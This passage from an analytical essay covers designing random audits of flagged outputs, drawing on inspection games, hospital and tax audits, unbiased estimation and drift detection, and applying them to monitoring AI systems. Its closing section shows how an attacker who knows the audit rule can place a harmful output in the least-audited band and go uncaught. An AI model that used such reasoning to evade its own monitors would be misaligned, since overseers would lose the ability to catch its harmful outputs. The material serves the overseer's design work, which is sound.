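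Avenhaus then lets the inspector commit, which produces the legal behaviour that simultaneous play couldn't. The inspector always verifies, but chooses the false-alarm rate and announces it credibly before the state acts. A higher rate means fewer missed violations, so the state violates below some rate $\alpha_0$ and complies above it. The inspector's payoff jumps at $\alpha_0$, where false alarms become its only remaining loss, and then falls as they increase. The best rate to announce is therefore $\alpha_0$. The state is indifferent at that rate but complies in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could do better by announcing a slightly higher rate.

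Suppose people subject to the three-band monitor can choose whether to produce a harmful output but not how it scores, the penalty equals the gain, and a false alarm barely harms them. Deterrence then requires a 50% chance of detection. Auditing the whole high band catches 40% of harmful outputs, and auditing a random third of the middle band adds 10 percentage points. The false-positive rate is 0.5% plus a third of 4.5%, or 2%. If everybody complies, all 10,000 outputs are harmless and the designer needs exactly 200 audits.

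This rule is almost the same as the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but now success means that the audits find nothing. If the penalty were four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection would be enough, and the designer could reach it by auditing a random half of the high band, or about 25 audits. This all assumes that people can't influence their scores. Avenhaus and colleagues also consider games over the statistical test itself, in which the inspected party manipulates the data.

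### Audits spread over many targets

An employee who wants to snoop in a hospital's records can choose among thousands of them. *Audit Games* models this choice with $n$ targets and a budget of one audit. The designer audits target $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the probabilities add up to one. If the employee attacks a target, each player's payoff depends on the target and on whether the designer audits it. The designer loses more from an unaudited attack, because the model assumes that an outsider, such as a journalist, will discover it.

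Take a hospital with two records, one belonging to a celebrity and one to an ordinary patient.

| Record | Employee's gain if unaudited | Hospital's loss if unaudited | Hospital's loss if audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

An employee caught by an audit gains nothing and suffers a punishment of 0.5. If the hospital audits the celebrity record with probability $p$, opening it is worth $1-1.5p$ to the employee, and opening the ordinary record is worth $p-0.5$. The two values are equal at $p=0.6$.

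The hospital solves one optimisation problem for each record the employee might attack. To make the celebrity record the employee's best choice, $p$ can be at most 0.6, and the hospital's smallest expected loss is $0.6\times1+0.4\times10=4.6$. To make the ordinary record the best choice, $p$ must be at least 0.6, and the smallest loss is $0.4\times1+0.6\times2=1.6$. The hospital therefore prefers the second solution. The employee is indifferent between the records at $p=0.6$, but the hospital can break the tie by auditing the celebrity record slightly more than 60% of the time. With more targets, each problem is a linear programme as long as the punishment is fixed.

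Under this policy, most audits go to a record that nobody attacks. A manager who looked only at the number of catches might move those audits to the ordinary record, and the employee would then switch to the celebrity record. Always auditing the celebrity record isn't ideal either, because the employee could then open the ordinary one without risk, and the hospital would lose 2.

The hospital can also choose the punishment, $x$. In the *Audit Games* model, it loses $ax$ whether or not anyone is caught, since severe punishments can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. Suppose $a=1$ and the employee can also choose to do nothing. With no punishment, the hospital loses about 1.67. With a punishment of 0.5, it loses 2.1, because the employee still attacks and the punishment itself adds a loss of 0.5. With a punishment of about 0.71, neither record is worth opening, and the hospital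 loses only 0.71. A moderate punishment is therefore worse than either none or one severe enough to deter. If $a$ were 3, the hospital would lose about 2.1 by deterring the employee, so it would do better with no punishment.

This dip complicates the computation, because a search that improves the punishment step by step can stop at one that isn't the best overall. The algorithm in *Audit Games* avoids this problem by using a property of the best solution. Except in a few special cases, which the algorithm checks separately, every target either receives no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the target under attack. The algorithm can therefore divide the problem into a manageable number of simpler ones and approximate the best policy to any desired accuracy.

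### Auditors who can check only some targets

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* accounts for auditors' specialities by limiting the audit probabilities. If only two privacy specialists, each with time for one audit, can examine a group of five suspicious record accesses, the five audit probabilities can add up to at most two, however many finance auditors are free. In general, the probabilities for any group of targets cannot add up to more than the number of auditors qualified to examine that group. Threat screening games have similar limits on combinations of checks.

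Once the probabilities meet these constraints, a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that the designer can turn them into a lottery over actual work schedules. Without the constraints, a plan could give each target a sensible probability even though no assignment of auditors could achieve all of them together. Working with the group constraints also cut computing time from 234 minutes to 81 for 200 targets and 100 auditors.

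The paper also covers punishments that differ between targets. In that case, the target that the attacker ends up choosing should carry no punishment. Removing it saves the designer money and makes this target more attractive relative to those the designer most wants to protect. This result assumes that the attacker will always attack something. If the attacker could decline, a punishment on that target might be worth its cost.

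### Alert types and uncertain workloads

The designer often doesn't know in advance how many suspicious outputs will arrive. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff access electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and the system raises more than 30,000 alerts. The alerts are grouped by type, such as staff opening the record of a colleague from their department or of a patient who shares their surname.

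In this model, the auditor puts the alert types in a random order and sets a fixed spending cap for each. The auditor investigates alerts of the first type until none are left or the cap is reached, then moves on to the next type, and stops when the budget is spent. Attackers know the policy but must act before the day's ordinary alerts arrive. An attack's chance of detection is the share of alerts of its type that the auditor investigates, averaged over busy and quiet days.

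One of their small synthetic examples had four alert types, an average of 19 alerts a day and enough budget for 10 audits. The best policy capped each type at three audits and chose randomly among four orders, starting with type 1 about 47% of the time and type 4 the other 53%. The caps keep one type from using up the whole budget on a busy day, and the random order keeps attackers from knowing which types will come last.

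Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues developed an approximate search. With small enough search steps, it came within about 1% of the best solution on average in the synthetic example. They then tested it on two real data sets. The first covered 28 workdays of hospital access logs from 2017 and seven alert types, which together averaged about 420 alerts a day. They sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, which gave 2,500 possible accesses. The second contained 1,000 credit applications and five alert types, with 100 applicants who could each make a fraudulent application for any of eight purposes.

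The researchers compared their policy with three alternatives:

- a random order of alert types, with caps from their own method;
- random caps, with the best order for those caps;
- a fixed order that starts with the most damaging type and investigates as many of its alerts as possible before moving on.

The game-theoretic policy produced the smallest losses on both data sets. In the hospital data, the loss fell to zero once the budget reached 90 audits, fewer than a quarter of the average number of alerts, because every simulated attacker then preferred not to attack. The fixed order did very poorly because attackers could predict which alert types the auditor would neglect. Random caps came closest but still produced considerably larger losses.

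The comparison favours the game-theoretic policy because the simulated attackers behave exactly as the policy's calculations assume. They know the policy, never make mistakes and value each violation at a figure the researchers chose. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these values are ad hoc and that they don't know how sensitive the results are to them. They also assumed that the auditor's loss always equals the attacker's gain, although a hospital may care much more about harm to a patient than about an employee's satisfaction. The test results are a good argument against predictable priorities, but they can't show that 90 audits a day would deter real employees.

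### Making every lie equally unattractive

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* moves from one attacker to a large population of people who report information about themselves. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants may understate what they own, and the agency can check only a fraction of applicants.

In the model, people claim a category $k$ and receive its payment. If an audit reveals a false claim, they pay a penalty at least as large as the payment. The designer chooses an audit probability for each category. If $u$ is the average benefit from falsely claiming a category, the audit probability that produces it is

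$$p_k=\frac{\text{payment}_k-u}{\text{penalty}_k}.$$

The best policy gives false claims in all the audited categories nearly the same expected payoff, $u$. Liars choose the most profitable category, so extra audits of a less profitable one wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. People whose honest payment is above $u$ tell the truth, and the rest lie.

Take three categories with payments of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows two possible policies.

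| Category claimed | Payment | Penalty | Audits if everyone is to be honest | Audits if the low group may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2.5 | None | None |
| Middle | 2 | 3.5 | 29% | Almost none |
| High | 3 | 4.5 | 44% | 22% |

The first policy sets $u$ just below 1, so even people entitled to the smallest payment have no reason to lie. The second sets $u$ just below 2, so the low group claims the middle category and the designer saves on audits. The better policy depends on the cost of an audit, the harm from false claims and the size of each group. In simulations with expensive audits, the best policy sometimes let everyone claim the top category, because nearly everyone was entitled to it.

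The designer does not need to know the size of each group in advance. The paper gives a learning method that tries a short list of policies over repeated rounds, and its average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed policy. The designer still needs to know the payments, the penalties and the harm from each kind of false claim.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

At some audit rates, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the designer has to predict what they will do. In the hospital example, the indifferent employee chose the option that was better for the hospital. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes instead that people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer.

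It illustrates the difference with two equally large groups, payments of 1 and 2, a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming the higher payment, and audits that cost 1. Everyone claims the higher payment if the audit rate for that category is below 25%, and everyone is honest if it is above 25%. At exactly 25%, the designer's payoff is 1.875 if people are honest but 0.25 if they lie, so under the worst-case standard the designer must audit slightly more than 25%. No single rate is best, because a rate slightly closer to 25% is always slightly better, but in practice the extra audits cost almost nothing.

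### When the budget is too small

A fixed budget creates a danger that a fixed cost per audit does not. The more people lie, the more thinly the designer must spread the audits over false claims, so lying becomes safer as it becomes more common. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds the budget below which this can defeat the designer. With $n$ people and a budget of $B$ audits, everyone claiming the top category is an equilibrium under any policy if

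$$\frac{B}{n}\le\frac{\text{top payment}-\text{second-highest payment}}{\text{penalty for a false top claim}}.$$

In the three-category example, the right side is $1/4.5$, or 22%. A designer with 10,000 claimants would need more than 2,222 audits to rule out this outcome. With only 200 audits, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gap between the top two payments. If the budget is too small, the designer can do no better than to use every audit on top claims and collect the penalties.

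With a larger budget, the designer can prevent the outcome by threatening to move every audit to the top category if too many people claim it. The designer doesn't have to carry out the threat in equilibrium, but people must believe it.

### When reacting to reports does not help

This threat is an example of an adaptive policy, which sets audit rates after the designer has seen how many people claimed each category. It might seem that such a policy should always beat fixed rates. But *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that it has no advantage when the designer pays for each audit instead of facing a fixed budget, provided two conditions hold:

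- no single person's claim noticeably changes the overall pattern of claims;
- penalties rise no faster than payments in proportional terms, so if one payment is twice another, its penalty is at most twice as large.

Many ordinary penalties meet the second condition. In Virginia, drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100, so when the toll rises, the penalty rises by a smaller percentage.

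People care only about the audit rates they face, not how the designer arrived at them, so any equilibrium under an adaptive policy is also an equilibrium under some fixed set of rates. An adaptive policy can only help to select a favourable equilibrium. Under the second condition, everyone who lies in the designer's best equilibrium claims the same category. A fixed policy can produce this outcome by making that category slightly more attractive to liars than the others.

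A designer who meets these conditions can publish audit rates and does not need to adjust them later. If penalties rise faster than payments, the guarantee no longer applies, and the best equilibrium may be more complicated. The paper also assumes accurate audits, and extending its results to noisy audits or small populations remains an open problem.

### Why commit to random audits

The best argument for this approach is that only the random draws have to stay secret. The ticket company can print its inspection rate on every ticket. *Audit Games* compares this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure after publication.

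Deterrence can also require few audits. At a fine of 20 times the fare, checking slightly more than one passenger in 20 makes everyone pay. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that larger penalties never hurt the designer in its model. If the penalty doubles, the designer can halve the audits and leave every incentive unchanged. But that model assumes punishment has no cost, so it can't be used to decide how severe penalties should be. *Audit Games* includes the cost of punishment and finds that it is sometimes best not to punish at all.

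When audits are random, the probability of auditing an output can still depend on how suspicious it looks and how much harm it could do, as in the examples of the three-band monitor and the two hospital records.

### What the designer has to know about the opponent

The main difficulty is that the audit rates depend on the opponent's payoffs, which can be hard to estimate. A transport company knows its fare and its fine, but a hospital can only guess how much an employee would enjoy reading a celebrity's record or how much they fear dismissal. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* acknowledges that the inputs to such models are never known with certainty.

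Small errors can matter a lot because behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. If dodging were worth €3.60 to every passenger instead of €3, a 5% inspection rate would deter nobody, and the company would need to check more than 6% of passengers. In the hospital example, suppose the celebrity record is worth 1.5 to the employee instead of 1. At the planned 60% audit rate, opening it is worth 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary record. The employee switches to the celebrity record, and the hospital's expected loss rises from 1.6 to 4.6.

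A designer can allow for this by auditing more than the estimates require. Checking 10% of passengers instead of 5% would deter them even if dodging were worth nearly twice the fare, but it would double the cost. A safety margin like this is harder to provide with several targets and a fixed budget, because extra audits of one target mean fewer of another.

Some inspection problems do not require these estimates. As the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger explains, if the inspector assumes a violation will happen and wants only to detect it as soon as possible, the best strategy depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Working out how to deter the violation requires "political parameters", meaning how much each side values the possible outcomes. A designer who doesn't know these can still randomise audits to make evasion difficult, but can't calculate how many would persuade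 an opponent to comply.

Deterrence also requires an opponent who responds to penalties. If the penalty $b$ is zero, the compliance condition $\beta < b/(b+d)$ requires a miss rate below zero, so even certain detection would only make the attacker indifferent. It isn't obvious what the penalty would be for an AI system. Retraining or withdrawing the system could count as one, but only if the prospect affects its behavior. If audits don't deter, they can still stop individual harmful outputs, and the designer should judge them by what they catch.

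Penalties also have little effect on honest mistakes, such as opening the wrong patient's record by accident. Suppose all the improper accesses in the two-record hospital are accidents, and 95% of them involve the ordinary record. Auditing that record reduces the expected loss by $0.95\times1=0.95$, while auditing the celebrity record reduces it by $0.05\times9=0.45$, so the hospital should always audit the ordinary record. The 60–40 split designed for a strategic employee would reduce the loss by only 0.65.

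## The measurement view: keep some audits random

A hospital that had audited only the celebrity record couldn't know that 95% of improper accesses involved the ordinary one. Similarly, the calculations for the 10,000 outputs assume that 20 are harmful and that six of those are in the monitor's low band. A designer who audits only suspicious outputs can't find out either number.

### Why auditing flagged outputs is not enough

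The plan that catches the most harmful outputs audits all 58 outputs in the high band and 142 of the 455 in the middle band. The designer can estimate from the results that these two bands contain about 14 harmful outputs, but the results contain no information about the 9,487 outputs in the low band. The designer would see the same results if the low band held 60 harmful outputs instead of six.

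| | Six harmful in the low band | 60 harmful in the low band |
|---|---|---|
| Total harmful outputs | 20 | 74 |
| Base rate | 0.2% | 0.74% |
| True-positive rate of the top two bands | 70% | 19% |
| Average catch from 200 audits | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The designer therefore can't estimate the base rate or the true-positive rate. Even auditing all 513 outputs in the top two bands would find 14 harmful ones in both cases. Treating the audited outputs as typical would overestimate the base rate, since about 5% of them are harmful, which is 25 times the true rate.

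The IRS judges its selection of returns partly by the no-change rate, the share of examinations that leave the tax return unchanged. This rate measures wasted audits, but not how much evasion occurs on unexamined returns. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that the agency had no process for testing whether its AI selection models did better than earlier methods. The report recommended using examination results to refine the models. Results from returns that a model selected can reveal its false alarms, but not the returns it wrongly passed over.

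### Weighting each audit by its probability

The remedy is to give every output a known, non-zero chance of an audit and then weight the results. If output $i$ has audit probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the output is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of harmful outputs is

$$\hat N=\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952) estimates the total number of harmful outputs by weighting each one found in an audit by one divided by its chance of being audited. A harmful output with a one-in-four chance counts as four if the designer audits it and as zero otherwise, so it adds one to the total on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average, however unequal the probabilities are.

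Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of an audit. It also requires knowing each audited output's probability of selection. A reviewer who looks at a few unflagged outputs because they seem interesting may find something useful, but nobody can calculate the right weights for those audits.

Suppose the designer moves 50 audits from the middle band to a random sample of the low band. Each harmful output found now counts as 1 in the high band, about 4.9 in the middle band and about 190 in the low band. The estimate is correct on average, at 20, but the 50 low-band audits have only a 3% chance of finding a harmful output, so the estimate for a single batch is usually around 14 and occasionally around 200. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 34. If the designer repeats this every week for a year and the rates stay the same, the standard error of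 the average weekly estimate falls to about 4.7.

The same weights give the true-positive rate. The designer divides the weighted number of harmful outputs that the monitor flagged by the weighted total.

### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose the designer draws all 200 audits at random and finds nothing harmful. If the base rate were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1.5%. So the designer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%, which corresponds to 150 harmful outputs in the batch. The batch actually contains 20, and at that rate a clean sample is the most likely result.

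Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take 1,497 clean audits. If the true rate is 0.2%, there is only a 5% chance that that many audits would all be clean, so the designer would probably find some harm and have to estimate the rate from a few cases.

Small reserves support even weaker conclusions. If 50 audits of the low band find no harm, its harm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or about 550 harmful outputs per batch. If weekly samples found no harm for a year, a total of 2,600 audits, that upper limit would fall to about 11 per batch.

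### Catching and estimating with the same audits

Ijiri and Kaplan's rule for estimation was to sample each group in proportion to its standard deviation. The table applies this rule to the three bands and compares it with other ways to use 200 audits. The last column shows the standard error of the estimated total. The true total is 20.

| Plan | High band | Middle band | Low band | Average catch | Standard error |
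|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the most | 58 | 142 | 0 | 9.9 | No valid estimate |
| Move 50 audits to the low band | 58 | 92 | 50 | 9.2 | 34 |
| Estimate most precisely | 13 | 33 | 154 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Choose all at random | About 1 | About 9 | About 190 | 0.4 | 31 |

The most precise plan puts 154 audits in the band that gets none under the catching plan. Harm there is rare, but the band is so large that most of the uncertainty comes from it. The most precise plan requires fairly good guesses about the rates before the audits begin.

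Moving 50 audits is a good compromise in this example because it keeps about 94% of the catches and estimates the total almost as precisely as a fully random sample. However, that precision depends on the monitor being good. If the low band held 60 harmful outputs, the standard error would be about 106 under the compromise and 60 under random sampling.

### Estimating the tax gap while collecting tax

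The IRS uses random research audits to estimate unpaid tax and separate operational audits to collect it. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could do both.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, uses a model to predict how much each audit would add to a taxpayer's bill. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins and draws bins at random, favouring those with higher predictions. It then picks a return at random from each chosen bin. Because the method controls the audit probabilities, it can weight the results as above. One setting determines how strongly it favours high predictions, and another gives every bin a minimum chance of selection so that no weight becomes very large.

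The researchers simulated the choice using the agency's research audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what each audit would find. Each year, a method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late. Every method started with two years of random audits. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

In the table, bias is the average percentage error in the estimate of misreported tax, and spread is how much that error varied between runs.

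| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| About a tenth random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| About a tenth random, estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
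| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The revenue confidence intervals overlap for all methods except the fully random one, so any revenue lost by keeping some audits random was too small for the experiment to detect. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave a steady but badly biased estimate, because the model was trained mainly on returns selected using its own predictions.

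Unbiased estimation looks less favourable when bias and spread are combined. The typical error is then about 31% for the first version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for the mixed plan with a model-based estimate. An agency that cared only about the accuracy of a single estimate might reasonably choose the mixed plan despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues reject it because public agencies often need a guarantee that their estimates are unbiased. Another, practical reason to avoid bias is that averaging many estimates reduces random error but not bias, which an agency can't measure without random audits.

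Tax evasion is also much easier to measure than rare harm. Almost half of the random audits changed the tax bill by at least $200, whereas only one in 500 of the designer's outputs is harmful. The simulation also assumed that taxpayers would not change their behaviour when the selection method changed.

### Fewer research audits, and audits that miss things

The IRS has moved towards a mixed design while cutting its research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office, says that the annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and about 4,000 for 2017. For 2021, the IRS used AI models to help select two samples, one of 1,500 returns drawn at random within groups, with every return having some chance of selection, and one of 2,500 returns with a high predicted tax change.

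IRS officials expect the smaller samples to make the overall estimate less certain, and estimates for particular groups lose even more precision. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, but now include fewer than 500 a year. Officials are considering whether operational audits can fill the gaps. GAO criticised the agency for adopting the new selection process before fully evaluating it and without a plan to do so.

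Random selection also can't correct for harm that auditors overlook. The IRS adjusts its research results statistically for missed underreporting, and GAO reports that the adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. They said the adjustment is difficult to check in the field because the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, two groups of examiners reviewed the same high-income returns and generally identified different potential problems.

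An overseer of AI outputs can usually have a second team of reviewers repeat an audit. Repeating a random subset of audits would show how often the two teams disagree, although both could still miss the same problem.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

Random audits can also be a poor way to reduce harm. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others. The random inspections also found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself.

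The treatment changed both the number of inspections and who chose the plants. To separate the two effects, the researchers modeled a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and uses it to target inspections. They estimated that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

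The threefold advantage comes from the model, so it is less certain than the direct finding that extra random inspections had little effect. Either result is a good reason not to replace targeted inspections with random ones. But the experiment was also useful for measurement, because it supplied the data behind the model. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the regulator still had poor information about pollution, even though it targeted inspections much better than chance.

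In the tax simulation, too, targeted audits raised over three times as much revenue as random ones. The ratio is about 25 for the 10,000 outputs, where harm is rarer and the monitor separates the bands well. Each random audit of those outputs therefore gives up a larger share of the possible catches, and 200 random audits still give a very imprecise estimate.

### Using cheap ratings to need fewer audits

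One way to improve the estimate is to use the monitor's ratings in the calculation as well as in the choice of audits. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider an evaluator who wants the average of an expensive rating $H$ and also has a cheap, fallible rating $G$. For audit allocation, $H$ is the audit result and $G$ comes from the monitor. After rating $T$ outputs cheaply and auditing some of them, the evaluator calculates

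$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G_t+(H_t-G_t)\frac{\xi_t}{\pi(X_t)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(X_t)$ is the probability of auditing output $X_t$, and $\xi_t$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts from the monitor's rating and uses the audits to correct its average error. It is unbiased even if the monitor's rating is consistently too high or too low. When the rating is accurate, the corrections are small, so the evaluator needs fewer audits to estimate them.

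The simplest policy audits every output with the same probability $p$. Let $V$ be the variance of the audit results and $M$ the average squared difference between the two ratings. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(V-M+\frac{M}{p}\right),$$

and the expected cost is $T(c_hp+c_g)$, where an audit costs $c_h$ and a monitor call costs $c_g$. With a fixed budget, the evaluator should minimise the product of the two expressions. Setting its derivative to zero gives

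$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\times\frac{M}{V-M}}.$$

If $M$ is at least $V\,c_h/(c_h+c_g)$, the cheap rating is too inaccurate to be worth its cost, and the evaluator should rely on audits alone.

Suppose an AI system fails on 30% of tasks, so $V=0.21$. The cheap rating has $M=0.05$ and costs a hundredth as much as an audit. The best audit rate is 5.6%. With a budget equal to the cost of 200 audits, we can get cheap ratings for about 3,035 outputs and audit 170 of them. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if we spend the whole budget on audits. Matching this precision without the cheap ratings would take about 600 audits.

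The evaluator can do better still if the cheap rating is more reliable on some outputs than on others. The best policy is to audit each output with a probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of its cheap rating, capped at 100%. If the cheap rating is an accurate probability $g$ of a yes-or-no result, the expected squared error is $g(1-g)$, so an output rated at 50% is more likely to be audited than one rated at 1% or 99%.

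Rare harm is a difficult case. The monitor that flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones has an error rate of about 5%, while the variance of the audit results is about 0.2%. By the formula, a designer who counts each flag as a 1 should use audits alone. The three-band monitor does better if the designer uses each band's probability of harm as the rating. If a rating again costs a hundredth as much as an audit, using a single audit rate for all outputs saves only about 1% of the budget needed for a given precision. Varying the rate by band saves almost half, by auditing the whole high band, about half of the middle band and 11% of the low band. But with a budget of 200, the standard error would still be about 0.23 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2% base rate.

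Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between language models. They estimated the win rate between two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, over 1,073 comparisons. The expensive rating was a majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a much smaller model, Gemma 3. They chose the policy's settings using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the policy with varying audit rates needed about 40% of the budget required without cheap ratings. When the data included only the comparisons where Gemma was most or least certain, it needed about 50%.

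The gains were smaller when the researchers had no related data and spent the first 200 expensive ratings on setting up the policy. Cheap ratings also helped in a test on human judgments of whether AI answers were correct and supported by a source document, but varying the audit rate added little because the cheap model's estimated uncertainty was similar across answers. A policy with perfect knowledge of the cheap rater's errors often did much better, so inaccurate uncertainty estimates are a significant limitation. The fixed-rate policy doesn't need those estimates and still improved on audits alone in every experiment.

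The method is most useful when cheap ratings are accurate, cost much less than audits, and have errors concentrated in outputs that the evaluator can identify. It estimates the average rating that the expensive rater would give, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as that rater, which in the Chatbot Arena test was another language model.

### Detecting a rise in harm

The base rate may rise after it is measured, so the designer also needs to detect increases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies how quickly the designer can do this with a limited number of audits. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, and Cao acknowledges using language models to help develop the proofs, so its results need independent checking.

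In Cao's setting, the designer sees every input to an AI system but must audit an output to learn whether it is wrong. An alarm should sound when the error rate rises above a safe limit $\tau$. The designer may audit at most a share $b$ of outputs before the error rate crosses $\tau$, and any number afterward.

Suppose first that the designer decides when to audit using only earlier audit results. If the error rate rises to $r$, the worst-case delay before an alarm is at least approximately

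$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)}+\frac{1}{b},\qquad h(r)=r\log\frac{r}{\tau}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}.$$

The probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ outputs is at most $m/A$, so a larger $A$ gives more protection. The first term is the time needed to collect enough evidence even if the designer audits every output, and it grows as the new error rate gets closer to the limit.

The second term is the wait for the next audit. At $b=1\%$, a designer might audit every hundredth output. If the error rate rises just after an audit, the next 99 outputs provide no evidence. The designer can start auditing every output after a suspicious result, but must first wait for an audit to produce one. Cao proves that no schedule based only on past audit results can avoid this wait.

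Monitoring the inputs can shorten the detection delay. Cao's method compares the average input in each block of outputs with the average during normal operation. If a block looks unusual, the designer audits every output in the next block. Only audit results can set off the alarm, because unusual inputs may be harmless. When a harmful change also alters the inputs, this method shortens the delay by at least about $1/b$ outputs. Monitoring the inputs doesn't help if the error rate rises but the inputs look the same, so Cao also tests a hybrid that reserves part of the budget for audits based on past results.

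In a synthetic test, the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, crossing the 10% limit. The input-based method raised an alarm after about 1,300 outputs at every audit budget. The fastest of 12 methods based on past audits took 4,692 outputs at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest.

Cao also used US census survey data to test models that predict income and travel time, both trained on people in California. When the models were applied to states where they made more errors, the best method based on past audits took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the input-based one. When Cao instead raised the error rate without changing the inputs, the input-based method failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 outputs in all 500 runs of the travel-time task with a 0.2% budget. The method based on past audits failed in two runs, and the hybrid in 49.

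The other main weakness was that harmless changes could trigger far too many audit requests. Inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from California's by a similar amount, but the income model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington. The input-based method still requested audits of more than 99.7% of the Washington outputs, because its budget limit applied only to data that resembled California's. A designer with 10,000 outputs and a budget for 200 audits could receive nearly 10,000 requests after a similar harmless change. A variant that resets itself after confirming that a change is harmless reduced the number of requests, but Cao tested it only on the income task.

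Rare harm also takes many audits to confirm. Suppose the designer wants an alarm if the base rate exceeds 0.5%, and the rate jumps to 2%. If the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 outputs must be at most 1%, the evidence term is about 1,100 audits. At a 2% audit rate, the wait for the next audit adds only about 50 outputs. A designer who draws at most 200 random audits per batch would need more than five batches to collect that many, even if the inputs revealed the change immediately.

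## How the audit rule changes when the attacker responds

Past audits show how harmful outputs scored under the old audit rule. An attacker who knows the rule can place the next harmful output where audits are rare, and the measured rates then no longer reliably predict how harmful outputs will score. A game in which the attacker makes a single choice shows how much this can matter.

### One attack against a known rule

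This example keeps the three score bands, with their 50, 449 and 9,481 harmless outputs, but replaces the 20 harmful outputs with a single attack. The designer has 200 audits and announces an audit rate for each band. The attacker then picks the band in which the attack will land, aiming to cause as much harm as possible on average. Auditing the attack prevents all of its harm. The designer therefore looks for the rule with the smallest loss in its worst band.

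The threshold rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma audits all 50 outputs in the high band and a random 150 of the 449 in the middle band. (The attack adds one output to a band, which barely changes these figures.) If an attack does equal harm in every band, the attacker chooses the low band, where the rule audits no outputs. The rule therefore misses the attack, although it caught half of the harmful outputs when their scores were fixed.

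The best rule here audits every band at the same rate:

$$\frac{200}{9{,}980}\approx 2\%.$$

Because the budget is fixed, raising the audit rate in one band would mean lowering it in another, and the attacker would choose the band with the lower rate. No rule can therefore guarantee more than a 2% chance of catching the attack, the same chance the designer could have achieved without a monitor.

The uniform rate is still a bad policy for most purposes. If the harmful outputs were 20 accidents with the usual scores, it would catch 0.4 of them on average instead of 9.9. The designer would give up 96% of the catches to raise the guarantee from zero to 2%. That makes sense only if the designer is nearly certain of facing an attacker who can get any score without giving anything up.

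### When a low score limits the harm

The attacker often does have to give something up to look ordinary. A false expense claim for €20 looks more ordinary than one for €2,000, but the attacker steals less. Suppose an unaudited attack causes 10 units of harm in the high band, 4 in the middle band and 1 in the low band.

Let $n_i$ be the number of outputs in band $i$, $h_i$ the possible harm and $p_i$ the audit rate. The expected loss from an attack there is $h_i(1-p_i)$. To keep it at or below some level $v$, the designer needs a rate of at least $1-v/h_i$, or no audits if $h_i$ is already below $v$. The best guarantee is the $v$ that uses exactly the whole budget:

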